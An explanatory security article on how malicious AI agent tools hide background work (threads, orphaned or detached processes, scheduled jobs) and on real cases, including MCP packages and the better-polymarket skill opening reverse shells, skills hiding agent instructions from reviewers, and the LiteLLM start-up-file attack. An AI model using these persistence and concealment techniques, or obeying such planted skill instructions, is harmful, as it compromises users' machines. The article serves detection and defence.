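# Detecting malicious behaviour hidden in background or detached processes of AI agent tools

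## How an agent tool starts work that continues in the background

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it call agent tools, which are programs that do things like read files, run commands or look something up online. Some users write their own tools, but many install tools published by strangers. This is a security risk because a tool can do the job in its description and return a correct answer while also starting unrelated work in the background. That work might copy passwords or open a connection to an attacker's machine, and it can keep running after the agent has finished and the user has closed the window. It is easy to miss, because a user who tries the tool gets the right answer and a reviewer who reads only the function that produces the answer finds ordinary code.

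An agent tool can start work that continues in the background without exploiting a flaw. Operating systems have for decades let programs start work without waiting for it to finish, and legitimate software does this all the time. To see where hidden work can run and why it's so easy to miss, readers need to know a little about how an operating system handles a running program.

### Processes, threads and parents

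A process is a running program. The operating system gives it its own memory and a number, the process ID (PID). Every process except the first has a parent, the process that started it, and the record of these relationships is called the process tree or process lineage. When someone opens a terminal and starts a coding agent in it, the agent's parent is the shell, the program that reads typed commands and launches other programs. On Linux and macOS, the chain of parents leads back to process 1, traditionally called init. On most current Linux systems, process 1 is a program named systemd.

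A process can have several threads, which are lines of execution that run side by side. According to *pthreads(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the standard reference manual for Linux, the threads of a process share its memory, its PID, its parent's PID, its user and group IDs and its open files. A plain process list has one row per process, however many threads the process has.

A process normally runs under the same user account as the process that started it, with that account's permissions. A tool that an agent starts on a laptop can therefore open whatever the laptop's owner can open, including documents, saved logins and the key files that give access to company servers. A weather tool needs none of these, but the operating system has no record of what the tool is for. It lets the tool open them all unless somebody has put the tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes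 and network addresses a program can reach.

### One tool call from start to finish

Many tools connect to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, though it usually runs on the user's own machine. In the arrangement that the MCP specification calls stdio, the agent application launches the server as a subprocess, or child process. They exchange text over the server's standard input and standard output, the channels that every command-line program has.

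Suppose the user asks how warm it is in Oslo. The model produces a call that names the weather tool and the argument "Oslo". The agent application writes that call to the server's standard input as one line of JSON, a text format for structured data. The server runs the matching function, which gets the temperature from a weather service. The server then writes the result to its standard output as one line, with the same ID as the request so that the application can match the two. The application passes the result to the model, which answers the user. The server keeps running and waits for the next line.

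The model receives only that returned text. Under the specification, the server may write only valid protocol messages to standard output. It can write logs to standard error, which the application may capture, forward or ignore. Neither channel shows what else happened on the machine during the call unless the server's programmer chose to include it. If the function also started a second program, the returned line about Oslo would be the same.

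Cancelling a call does not guarantee that the work stops. The application can notify the server that it no longer needs the result, after which the server *must not* send further messages about the request and *should* stop working on it as soon as practical. In documents of this kind, "should" is a recommendation that a server does not have to follow, so silence after a cancellation does not show that the server has stopped working.

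Shutdown has the same weakness, because all three of its steps apply to only one process, the server. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the version of the specification dated 28 July, the application should first close the server's input, then wait for the server to exit, and then terminate it by force if that takes unreasonably long. On Linux and macOS, this usually means sending a SIGTERM signal, which a program can handle in its own way, followed by SIGKILL, which it can't. A signal is a short notification that the kernel, the core of the operating system, delivers to a process.

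A skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability. It involves no long-lived server. When the instructions call for a script, the agent typically runs it through a shell. The shell starts the script as a child process, the agent application collects the script's printed output, and the script exits. The script still has the user's permissions, and the model again receives only text.

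In either case, the tool can run extra work in a thread inside the server, a child process, a detached process, or a job that a scheduler starts later.

### A thread inside a server that stays alive

The tool function can start a new thread and return its answer without waiting for the thread to finish. The server can also start the thread when it launches, before anyone has called a tool. The line that starts the thread is then in the start-up code, so a reader who studies only the tool function will miss it.

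A thread started by the tool keeps running after the tool returns. The server process must stay up to receive the next request, and the thread can run for as long as the process does, which may be all day. The thread adds no row to the process list, and its file reads and network connections appear under the server's PID, alongside the server's legitimate activity. Microsoft's *Win32_Process class*, the Windows interface for querying processes, includes the number of active threads in each process. An extra thread would raise that number by one, but ordinary servers use threads too, so the count alone isn't enough to identify a malicious thread.

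When the server exits, the thread ends with it. On Linux, the normal exit routine terminates all the threads of a process, as the Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)* describes, and Microsoft's *ExitProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)* documents the same behaviour for Windows. A forced kill on Windows also stops every thread, according to Microsoft. Linux also has a lower-level system call, a direct request to the kernel, that ends only the thread that makes it. According to the Linux man-pages' *exit(2)* (2026), the consequences of a process's end, such as its children getting new parents, follow only when the last thread ends. The main part of a program can therefore finish while its process continues in other threads.

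When the agent application shuts down in the recommended way, it closes the server's input and kills the server if it doesn't exit. If the application crashes, the kernel closes the channel, and the server reads an end-of-file mark. The server should then exit on its own, but the application is no longer running to force it to. If the server exits unexpectedly during a session, the specification recommends that the application restart it, which also restarts any thread that the server's start-up code creates.

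A skill's script has much less opportunity to do this because its threads cannot outlive its process. Work meant to continue after the script exits needs a separate process.

### A child process that nobody waits for

Most programming languages have two ways to start another program. In Node.js, a common platform for writing MCP servers in JavaScript, one function blocks the caller until the new process finishes, and the other lets the caller continue immediately, according to the Node.js documentation. A tool function that uses the second can launch a child process and return the temperature a few milliseconds later, when the child has only just started.

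The child process is easier to notice than a thread because it has its own PID and row in the process list, with the server's PID in the parent column. This remains true after the tool returns, for as long as the server runs.

On Linux, "waiting" also means collecting the exit status of a child process that has ended, which its parent is supposed to do. If the parent doesn't, the child becomes what the Linux man-pages' *exit(3)* calls a zombie. Nearly all its resources are freed, but a slot with its exit status and some usage statistics stays in the process table. A process listed under a tool server can therefore be a helper that finished long ago. Someone checking a machine for hidden activity can discount a zombie because it runs no code, though it is still evidence that the server started something.

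When the server then exits, its child processes generally keep running. On Linux, the end of a process does not in general cause any signal to be sent to its children. The same manual page lists exceptions for processes attached to a terminal and for groups of paused processes. A child can also arrange in advance to receive a signal if its parent dies, but a harmful program has no reason to do so. On Windows, a process's exit does not terminate its child processes, according to Microsoft's page on ExitProcess. The surviving child is now an orphan process, and what the parent column shows for it depends on the operating system.

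On Linux, an orphaned process gets a new parent. This is usually process 1, but an ancestor can register as a "subreaper", and the kernel then assigns the orphan to its nearest living subreaper, according to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*. Service managers such as systemd use this facility to learn when a stray process ends. On macOS, the parent PID of every surviving child becomes 1, according to Apple's *EXIT(2)* (1993), an old page that Apple keeps in its archive. On both systems, the live process table no longer links the orphan to the tool server, and anyone who looks later finds a process that seems to belong to the operating system.

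Windows records a process's parent PID when the process is created and doesn't update it when the parent ends. Microsoft's *Not even getting to the airtight hatchway* describes the parent PID as data that matters only while the child is being created. Once the parent has ended, its PID can be reused, which can make an unrelated process look like the parent. Microsoft's *Why is CreateToolhelp32Snapshot returning incorrect parent process IDs all of a sudden?* (2015) gives an example in which process A starts process B and ends, and an unrelated process C then receives A's old PID. A program that looks up B's parent now finds C. A customer had run into this problem when listing an application's children and finding two core Windows processes, wininit.exe and csrss.exe, among them. An investigator can rule out a false parent by comparing creation times, since a process created after its supposed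 child can't be the parent, but may lack the access rights to read the parent's creation time.

The agent's exit does not itself stop the child process. The agent application shuts down the server, by force if necessary, but forcing it to stop kills only the server's own process. Programmers can also stop the child by grouping the server with its descendants and ending them together. The MCP specification mentions Job Objects, a Windows feature for grouping processes this way, as one option for shutdown.

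### A detached process

Closing the terminal can still end an orphaned process. When a user closes a terminal window, the kernel sends a hang-up signal, SIGHUP, first to the session leader, which is normally the shell. A "session" here is a set of processes that the kernel groups together, often around one terminal. It is different from an agent session, which lasts from the start of an agent's work to the exit of the agent program. When the session leader ends, the kernel also sends SIGHUP to every process in the terminal's foreground group. A child process that a tool started is usually in that group while the agent is running, and SIGHUP ends it unless its program handles or ignores the signal.

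This protection doesn't cover every case. If the user quits the agent before closing the window, the shell has already taken back the foreground when the window closes, and the kernel doesn't signal a child left in the agent's old process group. An agent with a desktop window may have no terminal to hang up.

A programmer who wants a process to outlive the session that started it can detach it, for example by giving it its own session. According to the Linux manual page *setsid(2)*, a process that calls setsid becomes the leader, and at first the only member, of a new session and a new process group, with no controlling terminal. The call fails if the process already leads a process group, so the manual recommends starting a child process, letting the parent exit, and having the child call setsid. Permanent services have long started this way. An investigator who checks the process table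 later won't see the intermediate process, because it exits almost immediately, but a monitor that records process events as they happen can capture it.

The other method is to ignore the signal. The standard command nohup runs a program "immune to hangups" (GNU coreutils, *nohup(1)*, 2025). If the program's output would have gone to a terminal, nohup appends it to a file named nohup.out if possible. The program stays in its old session and process group, so a different signal sent to the whole group would still reach it, but would not reach a process that has moved to its own group.

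Node.js' *options.detached* describes a setting that, on Linux and macOS, makes a child process the leader of a new session and process group. On Windows, it lets the child continue after the parent exits and gives it its own console window. According to the same page, a child outside Windows may continue after its parent exits whether or not the programmer has set the option. Reviewers have reason to look closer at tool code that contains the word "detached", but code without it can also leave processes running.

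A detached process keeps running after the tool returns and after the server and agent exit. When its parent ends, it becomes an orphan and gets a new parent process ID (on Windows, it keeps the old one, which is now stale). It then runs until it finishes, it is killed, or the machine shuts down.

### A job that the system starts later

The last place background work can run is outside the tool's process tree. Every major operating system has a program that starts other programs: systemd on most Linux machines, launchd on macOS, and Task Scheduler on Windows. A tool can give this program a command and a time to run it, then return.

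An agent tool can start background work with a single command, such as systemd-run. According to the systemd manual page, the command by default asks the service manager to run a program as a temporary service. The service manager starts the program itself, so the program is detached from the tool and is a child of the service manager. The command returns once the program has started. With a timer option, only the timer starts immediately, and the program starts when the timer runs out. One of the manual's examples creates an empty file thirty seconds after the user enters the command. An ordinary user account can be enough, because another option sends the request to that user's own service manager instead of the system's.

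When the tool returns, there may be no extra process yet, so a check of the process list at that moment correctly finds nothing. The job doesn't depend on the tool server or the agent, so it makes no difference if either exits. At the scheduled time, the service manager starts the program as its own child. An orphaned process and a scheduled job can have the same parent process ID, but the orphan got that parent after losing its first one, while the job had it from the start. Even a complete record of everything the tool server started would contain only the short request to schedule the job, not the program that the service manager later ran.

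When a tool asks systemd to start background work, the request leaves a record. The service or timer appears in systemd's list of units (the jobs it manages), and the examples in the manual read the start-up messages back from the system log. A defender who checks both places may find this kind of work sooner than they would find a quiet thread.

Units made with systemd-run are temporary. If a tool instead writes a lasting entry, such as a permanent service or a recurring scheduled job, the system will start the program again after a reboot. Security specialists call this persistence, and removing it requires deleting the entry as well as stopping the process.

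### A weather tool that leaves a process behind

A harmless example shows how Linux records each process's parent. An agent calls a function on a weather server running on a Linux machine. The function runs curl, a common download program, waits for it to finish, and reads the temperature from its output. It also starts "sleep 3600", a program that does nothing for an hour and then exits, but doesn't wait for it. The function returns "7 °C", and a few minutes later the user quits the agent. The process IDs (PIDs) below are invented, and the last three columns each give the parent's PID at a different moment.

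| PID | Program | During the call | After the result | After the agent exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | systemd (init) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3900 | shell | 3880 | 3880 | 3880 |
| 4200 | agent application | 3900 | 3900 | ended |
| 4210 | weather server | 4200 | 4200 | ended |
| 4214 | curl | 4210 | ended | ended |
| 4215 | sleep 3600 | 4210 | 4210 | 1 |

During the call, curl and sleep are both children of the weather server, and the numbers don't show which one is part of the job. When the result arrives, curl is gone but sleep is still running. This middle column is the most useful one for an investigator because it shows a process that is still running after the call that produced it, with its origin still visible. Once the agent exits, process 4215 is a child of process 1 and the number 4210 no longer appears, so the origin is no longer visible.

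The agent's transcript has a single entry for all of this, "7 °C". If a program that reads key files and sends them elsewhere ran in place of `sleep`, the transcript and every number in the table could stay the same.

The table's entries depend on the set-up. If one of the ancestors were a subreaper, the last cell would hold that ancestor's PID instead of 1. On Windows it would still hold 4210, which would refer to a process that no longer exists or to an unrelated one that has reused the PID. If the weather tool were a skill's script, the script would exit as soon as it had printed the temperature, so sleep would already be an orphan in the middle column. If the function spent its idle hour in a thread instead of a separate process, the table would have no bottom row.

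### Background work that agents are meant to do

A process that outlives its tool call isn't suspicious in itself, because agents need such processes for ordinary work. A programmer building a website keeps a development server running so that each change shows up in the browser, and perhaps a file watcher that rebuilds the project whenever a file changes. Neither is supposed to finish, so an agent can't wait for them to exit before continuing.

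Agent makers have therefore built background work into their products. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user can ask for a command to run in the background, or press a key combination to move a running command there. Claude Code immediately returns a task ID and continues responding to the user, while the command's output is written to a file that the agent can read later. Anthropic lists build tools, package managers, test runners and development servers among the common uses. Claude Code ends these tasks when it exits, and ends any task whose output exceeds 5 gigabytes. Users can turn the feature off with a setting.

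Entire agent sessions can also run in the background. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has a view that lists every background session the user has started, by default across all projects. A terminal that looks idle is therefore weak evidence that the agent has finished, and a process that seems to have outlived its session may belong to a session that is still running.

Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* documents a similar feature in Docker's agent software. The agent can start a job, list jobs with their status and running time, view a job's output, wait for a job, or stop it. The documentation states that stopping a job also terminates its child processes. This matters because development servers often start helper processes. If the agent ended only the top process, the helpers could keep running as orphans, perhaps still occupying the network port that the next server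 needs.

A background task that Claude Code manages has an ID, stored output, an entry in a list and a way to stop it. The sleep process in the weather example has none of these. The weather server started it through the operating system, so Claude Code would have no task ID for it, and the cleanup that Anthropic documents is for Claude Code's own background tasks. Their absence doesn't prove malice, because a legitimate tool with a careless shutdown routine also leaves orphaned processes, and these look just like harmful ones in the process table. A monitor that raised an alarm at every orphan would therefore raise many false alarms, for example over file watchers that a tool failed to stop.

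## Working tools that also opened a remote shell

Attackers have published agent tools that open a remote shell in the background, giving the attacker a command prompt on the victim's machine over the network. Two well-documented cases are a family of MCP servers from September and October 2025 and a skill from February 2026. All of these tools did the job in their descriptions, but they also opened a reverse shell, which is a remote shell where the victim's machine starts the connection. Reverse shells get past the many firewalls that block unrequested incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

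### An npm package that changed after a month

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and also the name of the command that installs them. On 6 September 2025, an MCP server called @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server appeared there. It offered one tool, run_command, with which an agent could run commands on the user's machine and read their output. The security company Koi describes the first version as "completely legitimate" and dates the malicious update to 30 September. The package had collected hundreds of installs in between. Nobody has published a count of how many people received the malicious version.

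Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* is more critical of the early versions. Bruno Dias, a researcher at the company, found no built-in backdoor in version 1.0.5, but it ran any command a client sent without checking who the client was. Version 1.0.6 was the first with a remote shell. Checkmarx thinks the author planned from the start to publish something safe, wait for people to adopt it, and then add the backdoor in an update. It rejects the possibility that an outsider took over an honest author's account, based on the timeline and unspecified details of the account.

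The update added two remote shells. The first was in an installation hook, a command in the package's configuration file that npm runs automatically on the installer's machine. Legitimate packages use hooks for tasks such as compiling a component. This one was a "preinstall" hook, which runs before the main installation, and it connected to the attacker's server. Installing the package therefore gave the attacker a shell, even if the user never started the server it contained. The hook also ran under npx, a command that fetches a package and runs it in one step.

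The second shell opened at run time, but the two companies describe the trigger differently. Koi says it opened when the user ran the MCP server. Checkmarx found that the author had changed run_command to call an added function, which made the connection. If Checkmarx is right, a tester who started the server without calling run_command would not have triggered the second shell. Koi describes the second shell as a backup, because some organisations block installation hooks and a shell opened at run time would still reach them.

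A user saw none of this. The agent asked for a command, the command ran, and the right output came back.

Koi says its automated risk engine detected the package while scanning marketplaces. Dias reported it to npm on 1 October and npm removed it, but private registries that keep their own copies could still supply it. Someone may have noticed the package earlier, since Vulners' *Malicious code in @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server (npm)* (2025) reproduces a record dated 29 September from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. That date is a day before the one Koi gives for the malicious update, and neither source explains the discrepancy.

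The OpenSSF record lists mcp-runcommand-server as malicious because it communicates with a domain linked to malicious activity. OSV's *MAL-2025-46986*, an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, uses nearly the same words about a different npm package, mcp-server-everything. It attributes the wording to OpenSSF's Package Analysis project, which had flagged that package for the domain it contacted and the commands it executed. An automated system that watched behaviour may therefore have detected mcp-runcommand-server first, but the similar wording is the only evidence.

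### Three Python packages from the same campaign

By 10 October, packages with almost the same name had appeared on PyPI, the Python counterpart of npm. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) lists mcp-runcommand-server, mcp-runcommand-server2 and mcp-runcmd-server, which together had 1,600 downloads. Korolevski, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, found the same payload in all three and considers them a continuation of the npm campaign because they connected to the same address.

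Others had caught the packages before JFrog published on 19 October. OSV's *MAL-2025-191647* (2025) records mcp-runcommand-server as malicious on 10 October, lists eight affected versions and credits Kamil Mańkowski. The entry for the second package, OSV's *MAL-2025-191648* (2025), followed 56 seconds later, and OSV's *MAL-2025-191788* (2025) added the third, with two versions, on 13 October.

The packages' README openly described the connection in Chinese. In Korolevski's translation, the service "automatically connects to the specified IP:port during initialization". He suggests that the attacker may have disclosed the connection to make it look innocent. The word "specified" may have helped, because readers could assume that the user chooses the address, when the attacker's address was hard-coded.

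The same description appears on *mcp-runcommand-server*, a page by Socket, a company that rates packages. The page follows it with an automatic comment that the package had "a healthy version release cadence" because its last version was less than a year old, a check that a frequently updated backdoor would also pass.

The remote shell was hidden in the start-up code. Before starting the MCP server, the program's main function called a helper that opened the shell but was named as if it ran an initial set-up command. The function that handled run_command was ordinary.

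### Thread or child process

In the code that Korolevski quotes from the PyPI packages, the helper's command starts a second Python interpreter, which connects to the attacker, attaches its own input and output to that connection, and launches an interactive shell. The remote shell therefore ran in separate processes rather than in a thread of the server.

Korolevski does not show how the helper launched the command. If the helper had waited for the command to finish, the MCP server would not have started until the attacker disconnected, and the user would have noticed the tool hanging. The helper may have started the process without waiting, or waited in a separate thread. The quoted code is compatible with both, and in either case the shell runs outside the server process.

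The evidence for the npm package is thinner, but it also suggests a child process. Koi writes that the run-time code "spawns" a hidden interactive shell, and "spawn" is the usual Node.js term for starting a child process. A shell is also a separate program, so it can't run inside a thread.

How long each shell could run depended on which process held the network connection. Koi reports that the npm package's connection stayed open for as long as the MCP server ran, which suggests that the server held the connection and passed text between the attacker and the shell. If so, the connection closed when the server exited, and the shell would normally have ended too because it had no more input to read. In the PyPI packages, the second interpreter and its shell held the connection, so the server's exit would not have broken it. Both processes could have kept running as orphans unless a hang-up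 signal or a cleanup routine reached them. Korolevski does not report testing this.

Nobody has reported how long the shell opened by the npm package during installation lasted. npm waits for a hook to finish before continuing, so a shell that stayed open would have stalled the installation unless the package's author had detached it from npm.

A payload can run entirely in a thread if it doesn't need a shell. A remote access trojan, a program that waits for an attacker's orders and carries them out, can be written in the same language as the tool and run inside the tool's process. Two records from 2026 describe something close to this. OSV's *MAL-2026-3144* (2026) describes a PyPI package, whose name begins with "timemcp", that starts such a trojan as soon as a program imports the package. The trojan could run commands, copy files, record the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. OSV's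 *MAL-2026-3231* describes a related package, timermcp, that first stole information and then did the same.

Python finishes running imported code before it continues with the importing program, so a trojan that waits for commands must wait in a thread or another process if that program is to work normally. Neither record shows whether the packages used a thread or a process, so it is plausible but undocumented that their payloads ran in threads.

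### The better-polymarket skill

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own machine and loads skills, most of them written by strangers, from a marketplace called ClawHub. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks submitted files for malware, reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. Three days later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) analysed one of them, better-polymarket, which looked up odds on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events.

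The skill's main file had more than 460 lines of valid, well-organised Python. It queried the real source of Polymarket data, read the replies and formatted the prices. When an agent ran it, the following happened:

1. The script called a function named warmup before it had read its arguments, the words that tell it what to look up. A request for the help text was therefore enough to trigger the attack.
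2. The warm-up led to a second function with a name suggesting that it found a market by the short label in its web address.
3. Inside that function, in a block that suppressed error messages, the script used the download program curl to fetch a single line from the attacker's server, and executed it.
4. The line started an interactive copy of Bash, a common shell, with its input and output connected to the attacker. It used nohup, the command that makes a program ignore hang-ups, and put the process in the background.
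5. The script carried on with its advertised work.

The user saw the odds. If the attacker's server had been offline, the user would have seen the same odds and no warning, because the error was suppressed.

The trigger was placed much as it was in the PyPI packages. In both cases, the call was in code that runs at start-up, and its name suggested the routine preparatory work that programs often do there. The skill's script, however, exited after each use, so the attacker needed a process that could outlive it. VirusTotal states that the shell could keep running after the agent had exited, until someone killed it or the connection dropped.

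The nohup command leaves this shell in its old process group, so a cleanup routine that kills the whole group could still reach it. VirusTotal incorrectly writes that nohup detaches the process from the current session.

The company calls this a persistent backdoor, but it describes no scheduled job or registered service. A reboot would have ended the shell, and the agent would have opened a new one the next time it ran the skill. An attacker with shell access could also have manually installed a more lasting backdoor.

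VirusTotal doesn't report what first drew its attention to the skill. Its analysts followed the calls from the warm-up to the download, then learned what the second half of the attack did by requesting the payload from the attacker's server.

### What a process list and a connection list would have shown

A connection list shows a machine's open network connections and, with sufficient permissions, the process that holds each one. On a Linux machine, the code the analysts described would produce the entries below.

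| Remote shell | Process list while it is open | Connection list | After the agent exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm package, at installation | A shell below npm's own process | An outgoing connection to an unfamiliar address | Unknown |
| npm package, at run time | A shell below the MCP server that stays when the command has finished | The same address, probably under the server's PID | Probably nothing |
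| PyPI packages | A second Python process with a shell below it | An outgoing connection held by that Python process and its shell | Possibly both processes, as orphans |
| better-polymarket | A Bash process that remains after the script exits, with process 1 or a subreaper as its parent | An outgoing connection held by Bash itself | The same process and connection |

For the MCP servers, the process list alone is weak evidence. A tool that runs commands is supposed to start shells, so an investigator would expect to find one below run_command's server. A shell that is still there when no command is running is suspicious, but seeing it requires looking at the right moment or keeping a record.

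The connection list would have been more useful, because a server that runs local commands has no need to hold a connection to a stranger's machine. The better-polymarket payload opened its connection from Bash itself, so the list would have shown Bash rather than a download tool. That is even stronger evidence, because Bash normally leaves network traffic to other programs. A rule that blocked unapproved outgoing connections would also have stopped all of these shells, whatever the process tree looked like.

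A process list is more informative when it shows which program started each process. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes an October update that lets users write detection rules based on these relationships. In one example, PowerShell, the Windows command shell, is too common to be a useful signal by itself, but it warrants an alarm when the program that started it has no reason to do so. VirusTotal also found that such rules need testing against harmless files. An early version of a rule for lsass.exe, a core Windows process, matched 19 of 43 clean files because the sandbox reports gave lsass.exe a different parent from the expected one.

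Some malicious skills would have left both lists empty. In its February post, VirusTotal describes a weather skill called evilweather whose suggested test command printed the weather in London, then added the attacker's key to the file of keys allowed to log in to the machine over SSH (a standard remote-login service), and ended. The attacker could log in later if the machine accepted SSH connections from outside, but until then there was no process or connection to find. Only a check of the key file would have revealed the change.

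Another skill in the same post, wake-up, used the agent as the scheduler. It installed a file of instructions for the agent to process every four hours, so that the agent would keep contacting an outside server for new instructions. VirusTotal thinks the skill may be an art project or a social experiment. It is still a variant of a scheduled job, but neither systemd nor Task Scheduler would have had an entry for it.

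### How far reading the code would have helped

Based on the PyPI packages, Korolevski advises inspecting code before installing it and using trusted sources. The advice is sound for those packages because the call that opened the shell was in the main function, one line above the call that started the server, and the attacker's address was in plain text. Anyone who read the file from its starting point would have quickly found the call, and reading the README carefully might have been enough.

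The npm package is harder to catch by inspection because the backdoor arrived in an update. A careful reader in mid-September would have found a tool with poor security but no backdoor, and that review would not have protected anyone whose software fetched the new version two weeks later. Inspection works here only if someone repeats it for every update and checks both the server's code and the configuration file that lists the installation hooks.

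The better-polymarket package did not contain the payload. To find the code that downloaded it, a reviewer would have had to follow one harmless-sounding function into another in a file of over 460 lines. Even then, the reviewer would have known only that the skill downloaded and ran something, because the attacker could change the reply at any time, or send a harmless line to one visitor and a remote shell to the next. A reviewer can still reject any skill that downloads and runs code without explanation, and that rule would have caught this one, but it requires a judgement about an unknown payload as well as reading the code.

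Other packages combine this trick with an installation hook. OSV's *MAL-2026-13880* describes mcp-util-helpers, an npm package whose preinstall script collected details of the machine, including running processes, the names of files in the SSH folder and environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. The script sent these to an outside address, then executed the command or downloaded and ran the file specified in the reply. OffSeq's *Malicious code in mci-sdk (npm)* describes an installation script that fetched instructions from an anonymous text-hosting site and executed them in a detached child process. Nothing shows that mci-sdk was an agent tool, but the case shows that a hook can leave a process behind after installation ends.

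VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (21 October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious. Of these, 62% contained no malicious code, because the harmful part was a plain-language instruction to the agent. The other 2,500 or so, the group that skills like better-polymarket belong to, did contain malicious code that inspection could find. The post doesn't count how many of them left a process running.

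People often submit a file to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, so these numbers don't represent what a user would find in a marketplace. For the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, about 1.9%. Their count is from February and used a different method, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but theirs is the better guide to an ordinary user's risk at that time.

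VirusTotal's findings partly support Korolevski's advice. In most of the malicious skills, a reviewer who opened the files could see the harmful instruction or code. Only 90 skills, 1.4% of the malicious ones, hid an instruction: 56 put it after dozens or hundreds of blank lines, 28 in a comment that web pages don't display, and 6 in invisible characters. VirusTotal calls these counts lower bounds. It also notes that visible instructions may be written to look routine. The warm-up function worked this way, and a reviewer can read such code without recognising it as malicious.

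Automatic screening has helped, but it has not caught every malicious skill. After the reports of February 2026, ClawHub added two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, to block downloads of malicious skills. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still identified five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them after Unit 42 reported the skills.

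A campaign still active in November used malicious code in a form that reviewers could not read. *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), which summarises research by the company AIR Security, reports that an attacker had been publishing altered copies of popular coding skills since July. Installing or using one of them started a renamed but genuine copy of the updater for the text editor Notepad++, which still had its valid digital signature. The updater then loaded a malicious library from the same folder, and the library installed a trojan. On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the files. One of the skills was still available in a public directory, where three independent security audits had marked it as safe.

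## The LiteLLM package: a child process started with every Python program

Hidden background work can also come from a tool's dependencies, even if the tool's author is honest. Dependencies are packages of other people's code that the installer downloads with the tool, and most tools need them. Many agent tools depend on LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI.

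The attackers probably got LiteLLM's PyPI publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised five days earlier. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that its build system fetched and ran Trivy without pinning a version, and that the credentials were stored where every build step could read them. They believe the compromised scanner read the credentials there.

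### From upload to disclosure

The attack came to light because it crashed the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, which makes AI research software. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains a timeline and McMahon's conversation with Claude Code while he looked for the cause. McMahon had installed LiteLLM unintentionally that morning, because his code editor, Cursor, was set to launch an MCP server that depended on it. FutureSearch had written the server and mostly stopped using it. Cursor launched the server with uvx, a Python counterpart of npx that downloads a program's dependencies before running it. The server didn't specify a version of LiteLLM, so uvx fetched the newest one, which was six minutes old.

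| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | Cursor launches the MCP server, and uvx installs 77 packages, including LiteLLM 1.82.8 |
| 10:59 to 11:08 | Python processes multiply to about 11,000 |
| 11:07 | An empty file named sysmon.py appears in a configuration folder |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the laptop to restart |
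| 11:13 | He begins to investigate with Claude Code |
| 11:40 | A search finds the malicious file in the LiteLLM package |
| 11:58 | A fresh download from PyPI contains the same file, and he emails PyPI's security team |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |

The first public notice may have come slightly earlier. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that McMahon opened an issue at 11:48 on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's source code.

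The empty file at 11:07 was an attempt at persistence. The malware was supposed to write a script there and register it as a service. FutureSearch concludes that the forced restart interrupted the writing. Even a complete script would probably not have run on this laptop, because the malware registered its service with systemd, which Macs don't have.

The editor's own settings were a more effective form of persistence. Claude Code had deleted the infected copies from the laptop, but reopening Cursor later triggered the malicious package again, and McMahon had to ask for another clean-up.

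### A file that Python runs at every start

Each time the Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) starts, it checks the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in ".pth". These files usually list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". LiteLLM version 1.82.8 added such a file, litellm_init.pth. Its only line started a second Python process, passed it the malicious code in encoded form, and continued without waiting for it to finish.

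The interpreter runs such a file before the program's own code, so nobody had to import LiteLLM or call its functions. Any Python program triggered the file if it used the environment (an interpreter with its own folder of packages) where LiteLLM was installed. The program itself then ran normally.

The malicious code was well hidden. A reviewer could have read every line of FutureSearch's MCP server and found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's public source code was also clean, because the attackers had uploaded their versions directly to PyPI.

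The child process was also a Python program in the same environment, so it ran the same start-up file and launched its own child before doing anything else. That child did the same. This alone would have produced a long chain of processes, but the malicious code also ran its credential-stealing script as a separate Python process, which ran the start-up file again and made the chain branch. FutureSearch's original warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), calls the result an exponential fork bomb, meaning a program that keeps starting copies of itself until it overwhelms the machine. It describes this as a bug in the malware, which is surely right, since attackers have no reason to freeze a machine they are searching.

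In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the same malicious code in proxy_server.py, an ordinary module of the package, instead of a start-up file. The code ran only if a program imported that module. People use the module to run LiteLLM as a shared gateway to language models, so a developer who used only the rest of the library could install 1.82.7 without running the malware. Starting a new Python process did not by itself run the malware, so it could not multiply in the same way. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that 1.82.8 contained both the start-up file and the altered module.

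In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code runs only when a program imports certain modules of the package. In 1.82.8, it runs whenever a Python program starts, even if the program never imports the package. The official advisory, reproduced in full in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), incorrectly states that the code runs when a program imports any module of the package.

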